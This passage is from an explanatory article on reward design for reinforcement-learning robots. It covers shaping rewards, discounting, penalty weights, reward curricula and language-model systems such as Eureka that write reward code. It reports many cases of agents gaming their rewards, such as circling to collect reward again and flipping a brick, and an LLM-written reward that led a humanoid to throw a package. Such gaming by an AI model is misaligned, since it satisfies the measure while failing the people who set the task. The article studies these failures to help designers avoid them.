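Krakovna and colleagues add that the reward for the height of the brick's bottom face applied only while the arm was not touching the brick. That face is one brick's height above the table when the brick is stacked, and about as high when the brick lies upside down on the table, because the face is then on top. Both outcomes therefore earn nearly the same reward, and flipping is quicker and less likely to go wrong, so under that description flipping is the best policy.

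According to Krakovna and colleagues, a fuller specification would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top face of the blue brick. The first condition rules out the flip, and the second rules out a red brick that is upright and high but resting on something else. Krakovna and colleagues add that it is easy to miss one of these conditions. Each extra condition also makes accidental success rarer, which gives the designer another reason to add shaping terms.

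### Going in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the bicycle receives a reward of 1 for each metre it moves closer, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight to the goal gives a total reward of 1,000, and then the ride ends. A lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer and then 60 metres back, for a reward of about 60. Seventeen laps therefore give about 1,020, which is more than the whole trip to the goal.

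Riding directly to the goal earns reward faster, at 1 per metre against about 0.3 on the circle. With strong discounting it would have the higher return, so the missing penalty may not fully explain the circling. Randløv and Alstrøm also point out that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable for a bicycle. A rider that would probably fall over on the way to a distant goal can circle safely and still collect reward. A penalty for riding away from the goal, equal to the reward for approaching it, would reduce the net reward from each lap to zero before discounting.

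The same thing happened in Coast Runners, a boat-racing game where the designers gave a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course. As Krakovna and colleagues recount, the best policy became going round in circles and hitting the same blocks. Both the robot and the boat could return to an earlier position and collect the reward for the same progress again.

### When discounting moves the optimum

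Discounting can make standing still score higher than opening a cabinet, as in the earlier example. It can also distort how a robot moves even when it completes the task. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to reach a target one to five metres away. An episode lasts six seconds, and the robot earns the task reward only in the last second, based on its distance from the target. Penalties for motor torque, joint and foot acceleration, collisions and abrupt commands apply throughout.

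Rudin and colleagues chose this design to keep the penalties from competing with the task. The usual alternative is to reward a legged robot for matching a commanded speed at every step, but the robot then loses reward whenever it slows down to prepare for a jump. They compared the widest gap that each policy could cross with a success rate of at least 95%. The gap was 0.15 metres for the policy that tracked a speed, 0.65 metres for one that earned the distance reward at every step, and 1.2 metres for one that earned it only at the end. The speed-tracking policy also had an easier test, because it could crash after crossing and still pass.

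But with the end-only reward, the robot waited until the last moment and then sprinted to the target. Walking incurs larger penalties than standing, and discounting makes later penalties count for less, so the robot earns more total reward by putting the walking off.

The effect can be large. Suppose the robot takes 50 steps per second and the discount factor is 0.99. It can walk steadily for five seconds at a penalty of 1 per step, or stand for four seconds with no penalty and then sprint for one second at a penalty of 10 per step.

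| Behaviour | Total penalty | Discounted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Walk for five seconds | 250 | 92 |
| Wait, then sprint | 500 | 53 |

Sprinting doubles the energy used but nearly halves the discounted energy penalty. Both robots arrive in time to earn the same task reward, so the sprinting robot gets the higher return. Rudin and colleagues note that discounting does not apply to the energy a real robot uses.

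To counter this, they added a penalty of 1 for every step on which the robot moves slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. The penalty addresses only the symptom, since the discount still favours late effort, and a robot could in principle avoid it by pacing about. They also had to give the task reward over a full second rather than at a single instant. With a shorter window, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment, which would make a real robot crash.

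Rudin and colleagues write that minimising the penalties does not counteract the main reward in their design. This is true only if the penalties for the trip add up to less than the task reward. If they add up to more, the robot gets the highest total reward by standing still, as in the example of the arm and the cube.

Simulated pedestrians show this last step, from moving late to not moving at all. Kwiatkowski and colleagues considered using the energy that a person spends as the whole reward, with a minus sign. Their model gives the power used per kilogram of body mass at speed v as

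$$P = e_s + e_w v^2, \qquad e_s = 2.23,\; e_w = 1.26$$

A person uses energy at a rate of $e_s$ even when standing. The speed that uses the least energy per metre is $\sqrt{e_s/e_w}$, about 1.33 metres per second, which is close to people's actual walking speed. In the simulation, the energy penalty stops when a pedestrian reaches the goal and otherwise continues until the time limit, which should favour walking to the goal.

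With a discount factor of 0.99, however, they found that the best speed is zero. This is easy to check with the settings they use elsewhere in the paper: a walk of 8 metres, 12 steps per second and a limit of 200 steps. The energy penalties, in joules per kilogram, are as follows.

| Behaviour | Energy, undiscounted | Energy, discounted at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk at 1.33 m/s and arrive after 73 steps | 27.1 | 19.3 |
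| Stand still for all 200 steps | 37.2 | 16.1 |

Walking incurs a larger penalty at the start, when each joule counts almost fully. It avoids any penalty after step 73, but by then a joule counts for less than half. Walking more slowly doesn't help enough, since even the best intermediate speed gives a penalty of about 17.7. Over 2 metres, however, the discounted penalty for walking is only 6.5, which makes it easily the better option. A designer who tested this reward only on short walks would therefore see nothing wrong with it.

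Removing the discount would fix the ranking, but Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, report that training without it is much less stable. They add a reward for moving towards the goal and show that one particular size for it, $2\sqrt{e_s e_w}$ or about 3.35 per metre, makes the best speed independent of the discount factor. The reason is visible once the terms are together. For a pedestrian walking straight at the goal, the reward per second becomes

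$$-e_s - e_w v^2 + 2\sqrt{e_s e_w}\,v = -\left(\sqrt{e_s}-\sqrt{e_w}\,v\right)^2$$

This is zero at 1.33 metres per second and negative at every other speed, including a standstill. A pedestrian at the right speed loses nothing at any step, so how much the later steps count doesn't matter. The result relies on a simple energy formula and a straight path. A robot arm has neither, so its designer could at best search for a suitable weight by trial and error.

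### Capping the penalties

The simplest remedy is to cap the total of the added terms over an episode, so that any success scores higher than any failure. *RoboHarness-RL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a cap. It trains a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text, to control simulated robot arms by calling tools. Some tools move the robot, and others only return information, such as the position of an object or whether the task is complete.

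Before this training, the model had a habit of stalling. After a check showed that the task was incomplete, it would keep asking for information without moving the robot until it ran out of calls. Li and colleagues therefore give each episode i the reward

$$r_i = \mathbb{1}[\text{success}_i] - 0.5\,\frac{\min(e_i,\,160)}{160}$$

where $e_i$ counts the information calls that the model makes between a failed check and its next movement, leaving out the first four each time. However long the model stalls, the penalty can't exceed 0.5. A successful episode scores between 0.5 and 1 and a failed one between −0.5 and 0, so every success ranks above every failure.

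The penalty also gives the algorithm something to learn from on hard tasks. The algorithm runs eight attempts from the same starting position and compares their rewards. If all eight fail, the penalty still makes the rewards differ between attempts that kept moving and those that stalled.

A cap of this kind fixes the cube example, at least for a skilled arm. If the effort penalty can't exceed 5 and the reward for lifting is 10, a reliable lift returns at least 5 at any weight, while staying still returns 0. The same rule works for hovering. If the rewards for being near the goal can't total more than 4 in an episode, a success reward of 5 ensures that a successful episode always returns more than a failed one.

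However, the cap only ensures that a successful episode scores higher than a failed one. Training compares policies by their average reward over many episodes, so a policy that fails more often can still have the higher return. With the reward of 1 for success and penalties capped at 0.5, a policy that always succeeds but always incurs the full penalty averages 0.5, while a policy that succeeds 60% of the time and never incurs a penalty averages 0.6.

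The cap limits how much the penalty can lower the success rate. Let b be the largest possible penalty and p* the highest success rate any policy can reach. The policy that reaches p* scores at least p* − b. No policy can score more than its success rate, so the policy with the highest score has a success rate of at least p* − b. The loss is therefore at most 5 percentage points with b = 0.05 and 50 points with b = 0.5. On a task where the best policy succeeds 44% of the time, the 50-point limit does not rule out a policy that never succeeds.

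A small cap weakens the penalty, though. Li and colleagues skip any group of attempts whose rewards differ by less than 0.05. Two failed attempts currently differ by that much if one stalls for 16 calls longer than the other. With a cap of 0.05, it would have to stall for the full 160 calls longer, and most of their two-armed tasks allow only 80 in total.

The actual penalty also stays below 0.25 on those 80-call tasks, and a model rarely needs to stall to succeed, so the penalty does little to discourage successful behaviour. An effort or jerk penalty is different because an arm can't open a cabinet without effort. With reinforcement learning, success on the two-armed tasks rose from 31.2% to 44.0%, and the share of repetitive calls fell from about 10% to under 3%. These figures come from one run per benchmark and reflect the whole training method, so they don't show how much the cap contributed.

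The guarantee about episodes also depends on how the algorithm adds up rewards. Li and colleagues score each episode as a whole, without discounting, whereas PPO and SAC normally discount later rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99, a success reward of 1 at step 100 is worth 0.37 at the start of the episode. A penalty of 0.5 in the first few steps outweighs it, so an arm that stands still and fails scores higher than one that takes the penalty and succeeds.

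## Penalties that keep the robot from learning the task

A penalty can stop a robot from learning a task even when completing the task would give the highest return. In the cube example, where a lift takes 20 units of effort and earns a reward of 10, lifting is the best policy at any effort weight w below 0.5. But an untrained arm that succeeds in only 5% of its attempts earns an average of 0.5 − 20w per attempt, which is negative at any weight above 0.025. At weights between 0.025 and 0.5, the untrained arm therefore gets a higher return by staying still than by trying to lift.

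At w = 0.1, for example, five attempts in 100 return 8 and the other 95 return −2, for an average of −1.5. Training then makes the movements in the five successful attempts more probable, but it also makes trying at all less probable. The second effect is stronger if the algorithm can't yet distinguish the successful movements from the failed ones. As the arm tries less often, it has fewer successes to learn from, which makes the problem worse.

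At w = 0.1, the arm's task reward offsets the penalty once 20% of its attempts succeed. If it had practised without the penalty until then, the same penalty would probably have done little harm.

### Exploration costs effort

Most policies for continuous control explore by adding random noise to their actions, and an effort penalty applies to that noise too. If an action has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its expected square is μ² + σ². The quickest way for a policy to reduce a penalty on squared actions is therefore to shrink both μ and σ toward zero, so the robot stops moving and exploring.

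*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) showed the effect by changing which actions a policy could take. It compared the usual Gaussian policy, which can output any action, with a "bang-bang" policy, which can only push as hard as possible in either direction, and a third policy that can also output zero. The tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, walking on two legs and running on four.

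With dense rewards, the Gaussian policy, the bang-bang policy and the policy that could output zero all did about equally well. With sparse rewards and an action penalty, only the bang-bang policy solved the tasks. The other two ended with a return of about zero because they learned to take smaller actions instead of exploring enough to find the reward. The bang-bang policy always acts at full magnitude, so every action incurs the same penalty and the penalty doesn't discourage exploration. A Gaussian policy can produce nearly the same motion, so its failure looks like a learning problem, as long as the bang-bang policy's task reward exceeded its total action penalty.

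Bang-bang control, which constantly switches between extremes, is undesirable on most real arms because it wears out the hardware. Seyde and colleagues found that without action penalties, ordinary policies tend towards it on many benchmarks, which is a good reason to have the penalties. But on the four-legged runner, penalties on large and abrupt actions lowered the original running reward and made the gait only slightly more robust to disturbances.

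### A test with the best policy held fixed

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) isolates the learning problem in a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal along an invisible path. A step off the path resets the agent's position but leaves the path unchanged, so the agent can learn from its missteps if it remembers them. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. In one version, each step off the path gives a reward of −1/128.

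The penalty kept agents from learning the task at all, even though it was too small to outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. An agent that fell 20 times while searching would lose only 0.16 in reward, and one that remembered the path wouldn't need to fall again. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained six network designs with PPO, ten times each. Without the penalty, the five designs with memory reached the goal in 14% to 20% of test episodes, and the one without memory in 6%. With the penalty, all six had a success rate of 0%. The agents still moved at random, but only among squares they had found to be safe, until time ran out.

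A bonus for reaching unfamiliar positions undid the harm from the penalty. It brought the two strongest designs to between 55% and 59%, about what they reached with the bonus and no penalty. The bonus was 2.6 times the penalty per step in one version and only 0.3 times in the other, so even a bonus smaller than the penalty gave the agents enough reason to leave the safe squares.

Small positive rewards can have the same effect as small penalties. When the agents received a tiny reward for re-entering familiar squares, too small to change the best policy, the success rate of the designs with memory fell to between 2% and 7%. Exploration bonuses can also reduce success. When the agents already had a dense reward for progress along the path, one bonus lowered a strong design's success rate from 75% to 61%.

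A similar penalty caused no collapse on a second grid task. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a comparable place where the agent could stay without being penalized. Even without the penalty, several designs did no better than guessing on that task, but the two that had learned it lost only seven or eight percentage points when the penalty was added. A robot arm, however, can usually avoid such a penalty by holding still.

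### Stiff fingers and slow backflips

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, measured what penalties did to pairs of simulated Shadow Hands. They penalised the joint torques τ and the energy used, where $\dot q$ is the joint velocity:

$$0.01\,\lVert\tau\rVert^2 + 0.02\,\tau^\top \dot q$$

They multiplied both coefficients by the scale of each task's reward. Average success over four tasks fell from 71% to 45%. Success fell from 63% to 0% for unscrewing a bottle cap, from 66% to 38% for handling a pen, from 74% to 63% for throwing and catching, and from 83% to 78% for handing over an object. Only the bottle-cap result is clear, because each task had five training runs and the runs differed widely. In the bottle-cap task, the fingers stayed almost straight, which saves torque but makes it hard to twist a cap.

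The original task rewards already included a small penalty on actions, so the experiment compared a larger penalty with a smaller one. It can't show whether keeping the fingers straight was the best policy under the new reward or just where learning stopped.

Ding and colleagues compared the penalties with their own method, a reward model trained on people's judgements of which hand movements look more human. Policies trained with that reward had an average success rate of 69%. However, these policies could already do the tasks when the reward was added, whereas the penalised policies seem to have had the penalties from the start, which may explain some of the gap.

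A penalty can also slow learning without stopping it. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), a penalty on action changes, weighted at 0.1, made a simulated character move smoothly but learn more slowly, especially on a backflip. The right weight differed from task to task.

### Learning the task first

If a penalty mainly hinders early learning, a designer can add it once the robot has some skill. A reward that changes on a schedule during training is called a reward curriculum. Freitag and colleagues trace the approach to 2019 work on legged robots, where training started with locomotion and gradually increased the weight of other penalties. Their version, published in March 2026, has two stages.

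The total reward is the weighted sum described earlier, with weight w on the auxiliary reward and 1 − w on the base reward. For the arm tasks, the auxiliary reward is the sum of the smoothness, jerk and effort penalties.

Training then runs as follows:

1. The robot trains with w = 0, so only the base reward counts.
2. The program fits a line to the recent history of the average base reward, using a method that gives less influence to outliers. It ends the first stage when the slope stays below 0.001 for ten checks in a row and the base reward is more than 1.5 times what a random policy earned. The second condition prevents a switch before learning has begun.
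3. Over the next 200,000 steps, w rises in a straight line from zero to its target, and then stays there.

Algorithms such as SAC learn from stored experience, so changing w makes the rewards stored with old steps out of date. Freitag and colleagues therefore store the base and auxiliary rewards separately and compute the total with the current w each time they reuse a step. An early success then remains useful, with its effort penalty weighted by the new w.

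The base reward includes shaping terms, so the first stage does not train on success alone, and the experiments test only the timing of behavioural terms. Freitag and colleagues prefer a gradual trade-off to the alternative, hard constraints, because effort and smoothness have no natural limit to enforce.

The details of the schedule mattered little. Switching after 250,000 steps was worse than switching later, but better than using the full reward from the start. Raising w abruptly worked nearly as well as raising it slowly. This is mildly reassuring, because Lee warns that an abrupt change of reward shifts the critic's learning targets and can create new loopholes.

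*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) described a forerunner of the two-stage method. In its experiments, resetting the networks at the switch greatly lowered performance, but deleting the stored experience made little difference. In the 2026 experiments, the reset networks eventually recovered. One possible reason is that the 2024 method applied the full penalty at once, whereas the 2026 method gave a reset policy time to relearn the task while the penalty was small.

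### What the two-stage method changed

Freitag and colleagues tested the two-stage method on four ManiSkill3 tasks: picking up a cube, pulling a cube, pulling a cube with a tool, and standing a peg upright. They used SAC and TD3, another off-policy algorithm, with three random seeds each. The average success rate was 62.1% with w = 0.25 from the start and 97.6% with the two-stage method and the same final weight.

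The success rates alone don't show which mechanism was responsible. Scoring both policies under the same full reward, as Knox and colleagues suggest for bad behaviour, can help. If the more successful policy also has the higher return, the penalised robot failed to learn a policy that scores better under its own reward. Freitag and colleagues did not set this up as a test, but they report the average full reward for each task at w = 0.25.

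| Task | TD3, penalties from the start | TD3, two stages | SAC, penalties from the start | SAC, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a cube with a tool | −0.02 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Pull a cube | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Pick up a cube | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Stand a peg upright | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The penalties clearly kept the robot from learning to pull a cube with a tool. A much better policy existed under the full reward, but neither algorithm found it when the penalties were on from the start. The average reward differs slightly from the discounted return that the algorithms maximise, but discounting over 50 steps is unlikely to reverse such a large gap. This task suffered most, probably because the arm has to pick up the tool before it can make progress with the cube.

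The results on the other tasks are less clear. The gains on the peg task are small compared with the variation between seeds. On the cube-pulling and cube-picking tasks, the two-stage policies had slightly lower full rewards, even though Freitag and colleagues report that success was equal or better. The penalties may have allowed a slightly less successful policy to earn a higher full reward, or the two-stage policies may not have finished learning to move gently. The gains and losses on the three tasks without a tool cancel out, so the whole improvement in average reward, from 0.282 to 0.349, comes from the tool task.

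The results on 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite were similarly uneven. At w = 0.5, the two-stage method raised the average base reward from 0.419 to 0.594. The largest gain was on a task where a finger spins an object. The finger never learned to spin it when the penalty applied from the start, but learned to spin it almost perfectly with two stages. The full reward also rose, from 0.44 to 0.83 with SAC and from 0.46 to 0.77 with TD3, so the penalty had again blocked learning. On an easier task, where the finger turns an object to a target, the two-stage method did worse on both the task and the full reward.

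### Where a curriculum stops helping

In the cube example, a curriculum can raise the largest workable penalty weight from 0.025 to nearly 0.5. Above 0.5, an arm that has learned to lift will unlearn it once the penalty takes effect. The limit is lower if the arm lifts less reliably at the end of the first stage, falling to 0.35 if 70% of its lifts succeed.

On the ManiSkill3 tasks, the two-stage method kept success close to 100% at w = 0.25. Success fell at 0.5, and at 0.75 every method had a success rate near zero. The two-stage policies had already learned the tasks and then stopped succeeding at them, which suggests that the best policy had changed.

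In 2024 experiments, Freitag and colleagues trained SAC to swing up a pole on a cart with different weights on the effort penalty, then scored every policy with a weight of 1. Some policies were trained in two stages, with the penalty added only in the second. The two-stage policy trained with a weight of 0.5 scored 725, while the one trained with a weight of 1 scored −79, about the same as the policy that had the penalty from the start. Swinging up the pole therefore earned far more reward even with the heavier penalty, but the policy trained with that penalty still lost the skill. Freitag and colleagues list this kind of decline in the second stage as an open problem and note that the method hadn't been tried on real robots.

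In another task, a simulated mobile robot has to drive to a goal around obstacles, with auxiliary rewards for keeping to a set speed, avoiding acceleration and staying near a planned path. Averaged over three weights, the two-stage method of 2026 raised the robot's success rate from 52.4% to 65.8%. In the 2024 experiments, adding any one of the behavioural terms to the first stage lowered success. Freitag and colleagues left out a penalty for collisions because it had mostly hindered exploration without improving the final policies.

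However, the auxiliary rewards on this robot can be positive. Freitag and colleagues let each term range from −1 to 1 because a robot that only lost reward might learn to crash immediately to end the episode. Positive rewards create the risk that the robot will prolong the episode to collect more of them. At w = 0.25, driving at the right speed without accelerating earns a total of 0.25 per step from two of the terms. Over 300 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99, that comes to about 24, while reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the episode. The robot could in principle earn more by driving in circles. Plain TD3 did collect slightly more reward than the two-stage version, partly through longer episodes.

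Freitag and colleagues noticed a more severe form of the problem. When they also applied the weighting to the goal reward, w = 0.5 halved it, and they concluded that collecting only the auxiliary rewards had become the better policy. They then kept the goal reward at full size throughout.

### Order and scale

In *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2024) found almost no benefit from a reward curriculum. They trained a simulated truck to drive 2,200 metres along a highway. The reward subtracted €50 per hour for the driver, €0.50 per kilowatt-hour and €1,000 for a collision, and added €2.78 in revenue for arriving.

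With this reward, the truck drove very slowly. In one set of runs it averaged 2.4 metres per second and arrived in 3.6% of episodes. Multiplying the revenue by 36 raised arrivals to 98.8%. The faster truck also had lower running costs, €3.58 per episode against €6.88, because the slow truck's driver had to be paid for longer. Even at the original prices, then, arriving was worth about €6 more per episode. But PPO discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per second. If each truck's costs were spread evenly over the trip, discounting leaves an advantage of less than €0.20, ignoring collisions and lane changes.

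Pathare and colleagues' curriculum began with safety and driver cost, then added energy cost, and finally the revenue for arriving. They also tried dividing each step's driver and energy costs by the distance travelled in that step. The table gives the share of episodes in which the truck arrived.

| Costs | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | No curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.8% | 10.4% | 7.2% | 2.5% |
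| Divided by distance | 57.5% | 49.2% | 73.5% | 73.3% |

With the original costs, the truck lost most of its skill when the energy cost was added in the second stage, and its average speed fell from 11.4 to 3.8 metres per second. Adding revenue in the third stage didn't restore the skill. Dividing the costs by distance worked far better, with or without the curriculum. A truck that barely moves then incurs a very large cost per step, so it can no longer keep its costs low by crawling. At 22 metres per second, the division also makes both costs 22 times smaller, which gives the revenue much more influence.

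This doesn't contradict the results on robot arms, because Freitag and colleagues taught the task before adding the penalties, while Pathare and colleagues used nearly the reverse order, introducing the costs before the reward for arriving. Their results show that a designer should check the size of each term before building a schedule.

Recent robot projects often combine a schedule with other safeguards. The walking reward in *Shape Your Body* (2026) multiplies 19 penalties by a single curriculum coefficient between 0 and 1, while the reward for following the commanded speed keeps its full weight. If the penalties outweigh the rewards at a given step, the designers set the total to zero, so a clumsy robot doesn't get a negative reward for trying to walk. But once the total is zero, moving even more roughly doesn't reduce it further.

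Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar order for a humanoid robot in *Humanoid Badminton*. They first trained the part of the controller that chooses strokes to return the shuttlecock, then added a reward for natural-looking movement. In simulation, the complete system returned 88.3% of serves, compared with 79.0% for a policy that learned to control the joints directly. The two systems differ in much more than the timing of the reward, including the use of human motion data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the order contributed.

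## How people and language models choose reward terms

The range of workable weights for a jerk penalty depends on how much movement the task requires and how reliable the robot becomes, and the designer learns both only by training the robot. Most designers therefore search for terms and weights by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way.

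### Trial and error

For an arm that has to open a cabinet, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The designer writes down what seems to matter, such as the distance to the handle, the angle of the door and the jerk, and guesses a weight for each.
2. An algorithm trains a policy on the sum, usually with settings that worked on an earlier task.
3. The designer watches a few episodes and looks at the curves for the success rate and the separate terms.
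4. The designer changes whatever seems responsible for the worst fault and trains again.

Suppose a designer is training a robot arm to open a door. The first policy makes the arm shake, so the designer adds a jerk penalty. The next policy moves the arm smoothly but stops short of the handle, so the designer doubles the reward for reaching. The third policy hovers at the handle, so the designer raises the success bonus, and the arm then opens the door. The jerk penalty may still be far too heavy, with the other two changes only making up for it, but nobody has a reason to check because the arm now works.

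Chance also affects which reward a designer chooses, because two training runs with the same reward can end with quite different success rates. Suppose ten versions of a reward are equally good, each is trained once, and the success rate of a single run has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best of the ten runs will on average land about 15 points above the true rate, and the designer will keep that version even though it is no better than the others.

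### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

The designer also tries each version with only one algorithm and one set of settings. Booth and colleagues tested how much this matters in a small grid world, where an agent has to eat as often as it can in 200 steps. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The task score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

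Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions, ten times each, with Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each state. They ranked the reward functions by the task score collected over all of training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. If there are no ties, the two rankings agree on the order of about 54% of pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. The rankings for learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 had a correlation of 0.11.

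One reward function gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for any other state. Over 2,000 training episodes, the agent was not hungry for between 5,000 and 20,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and for between 87,000 and 102,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.8.

Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, as it did for the simulated pedestrians, which makes the discount results less surprising. The learning rate and the choice of algorithm don't affect which policy is best. Booth and colleagues used 107 reward functions that people had written to compare Q-learning with three methods based on neural networks, PPO, A2C and DDQN. Five of the six correlations between algorithms lay between −0.08 and 0.13. The sixth, between PPO and A2C, which work in similar ways, was 0.25. With one reward function, the agent stayed fed for about 232,000 steps of training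 under DDQN and for 107 steps under A2C.

Many of the 5,196 reward functions were presumably poor under every setting, and the order of poor ones is mostly noise, which lowers the correlations. Which reward function is best matters more to a designer, and that changed in every comparison of settings and in five of the six comparisons of algorithms. The exception was again PPO and A2C, for which the plain task score was the best of the 107 rewards.

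If a team tunes a reward with PPO and then reports that SAC does worse on it, the difference may come from the reward rather than the algorithms. Booth and colleagues recommend separating the reward that defines the true measure of the task, which stays fixed, from the reward given to the algorithm, which the designer may tune like any other setting.

### What thirty practitioners wrote

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to solve the same task. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and the ten with the best agents earned a bonus. Each participant tried 4.1 reward functions on average. Every available algorithm could learn from the task score alone, yet 97% of participants added shaping.

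The food and water could be in neighbouring or opposite corners, and a correct reward had to work for both. The correct policy scored highest under 83% of the submitted rewards when the corners were neighbouring, but under only 47% when they were opposite.

The usual cause was that people scored each situation by how good it seemed. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being only hungry is better than being only thirsty, and being both is worst. The participant set the rewards per step to 1 for neither, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. The order is sensible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink.

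Like the hovering arm, the agent earns more reward by staying where it is than by doing the task. With the food nine steps away, a lucky agent walks there without getting thirsty (9 × 0.3 = 2.7), eats for about ten steps before thirst sets in (10), and walks back hungry and thirsty (−9). It collects about 3.7 in 28 steps, whereas staying at the water earns up to 8.4 over the same period. Most trips earn less than 3.7 because the agent usually gets thirsty on the way to the food.

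In the recorded sessions, 83% of participants ranked situations in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant pointed out that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward of 0.5 for that state.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants (15 of the 22 they could assess) had fitted the reward to their algorithm. They counted participants who had tried and discarded a reward that did better than the one they submitted, by a threshold of 20,000 fed steps out of a possible million, with at least one of three standard algorithms. Participants who discarded several rewards had several chances to cross this threshold, so 68% may be too high. Some cases are beyond doubt, though, such as the participant who discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN and submitted one that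 scored about 1,000.

A grid world with four reward values is much simpler than a robot arm with a dozen reward terms. The grid world probably makes reward design look easier than it is, since the participants could retrain in minutes and knew exactly what the task score was. Lee, Hong and Agrawal had twelve students write rewards for a simulated cabinet task, which is closer to robotics.

### Eureka

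A language model can do the writing and adjusting. The best-known system of this kind is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built on GPT-4. It needs a task description, the simulator's source code without the reward, and a task measure F that scores a trained policy. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The language model writes 16 reward functions as code.
2. PPO trains a policy on each one in Isaac Gym.
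3. F scores the policies, and the reward behind the best one wins the round.
4. The language model receives the winning code with a record of how F and each reward term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

For each task, Ma and colleagues made five runs of five rounds each, training 400 policies in total. Without the record of the separate reward terms, the average score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%.

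Eureka's rewards beat those of the benchmarks' designers on 83% of 29 tasks. They matched or beat the human rewards on 15 of the 20 tasks with two dexterous hands. The comparison favored the human rewards in one respect, because Ma and colleagues used PPO settings that had been tuned for those rewards. This 2023 result led to a series of systems with better search methods.

Eureka looks less dependable in a newer comparison, *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reran it with Qwen3-Max as the language model. On the task where a Shadow Hand turns a cube, Eureka's reward led to a task score of 4.93, against 6.94 for the human reward, although the runs varied a lot. Eureka gives the model only the best reward from the latest round, so after a bad round the model starts from worse code. R2E instead keeps the five best rewards from the whole search. On a task where an arm opens a cabinet,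 R2E scored 1.00 and Eureka 0.38, but the human reward scored only 0.12 and was evidently a weak baseline.

### The measure that picks the winner

Eureka automates the trial and error, but someone still has to write F, and a reward can score well even if it produces a bad habit that F doesn't measure. If F is the success rate at opening a cabinet, a reward whose policy slams the door open scores as high as one whose policy opens it gently. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not fully match what people want. When they used written human feedback instead of F to judge rewards for a running humanoid, the humanoid ran a little slower, but most of the 20 viewers preferred it.

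In a manipulation task from *RDA*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a humanoid that walks to a package, stands behind it, and pushes it to a target while keeping contact. The success measure checks only where the package ends up. Eureka, rerun with GPT-5, produced a humanoid that threw the package.

Their own system, RDA, adds a vision-language model that watches videos of each policy and scores it on every part of the instruction. In one round it found a humanoid pushing a package with its torso, because the reward for moving the package outweighed the reward for placing both hands on it. The new code multiplied the reward for forward motion by a contact score for the worse-placed hand, so the humanoid couldn't make up for poor contact by pushing harder, as it can when the rewards are added.

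| Tasks | Measure | Benchmark's dense reward | Eureka | RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Success | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Follows the instruction | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Follows the instruction | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

On the humanoid tasks, policies trained with RDA's rewards succeeded in 42% of episodes, slightly less often than those trained with Eureka's, while policies trained with the benchmark's own rewards succeeded in 8%. Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored how well the policies followed the instruction, so those scores are less reliable than the success rates. Eureka's prompts also asked its language model to maximise success, which must have encouraged the throwing. On short tabletop tasks, the success rate was a good enough measure, presumably because a robot can plug in a charger in few ways that a designer would object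 to.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, had a language model write the task measure as well as the reward. They report results comparable to Eureka's or better. This saves work, but if the model misunderstands the task, the reward and the measure can contain the same mistake, and the loop has no other check that would reveal it.

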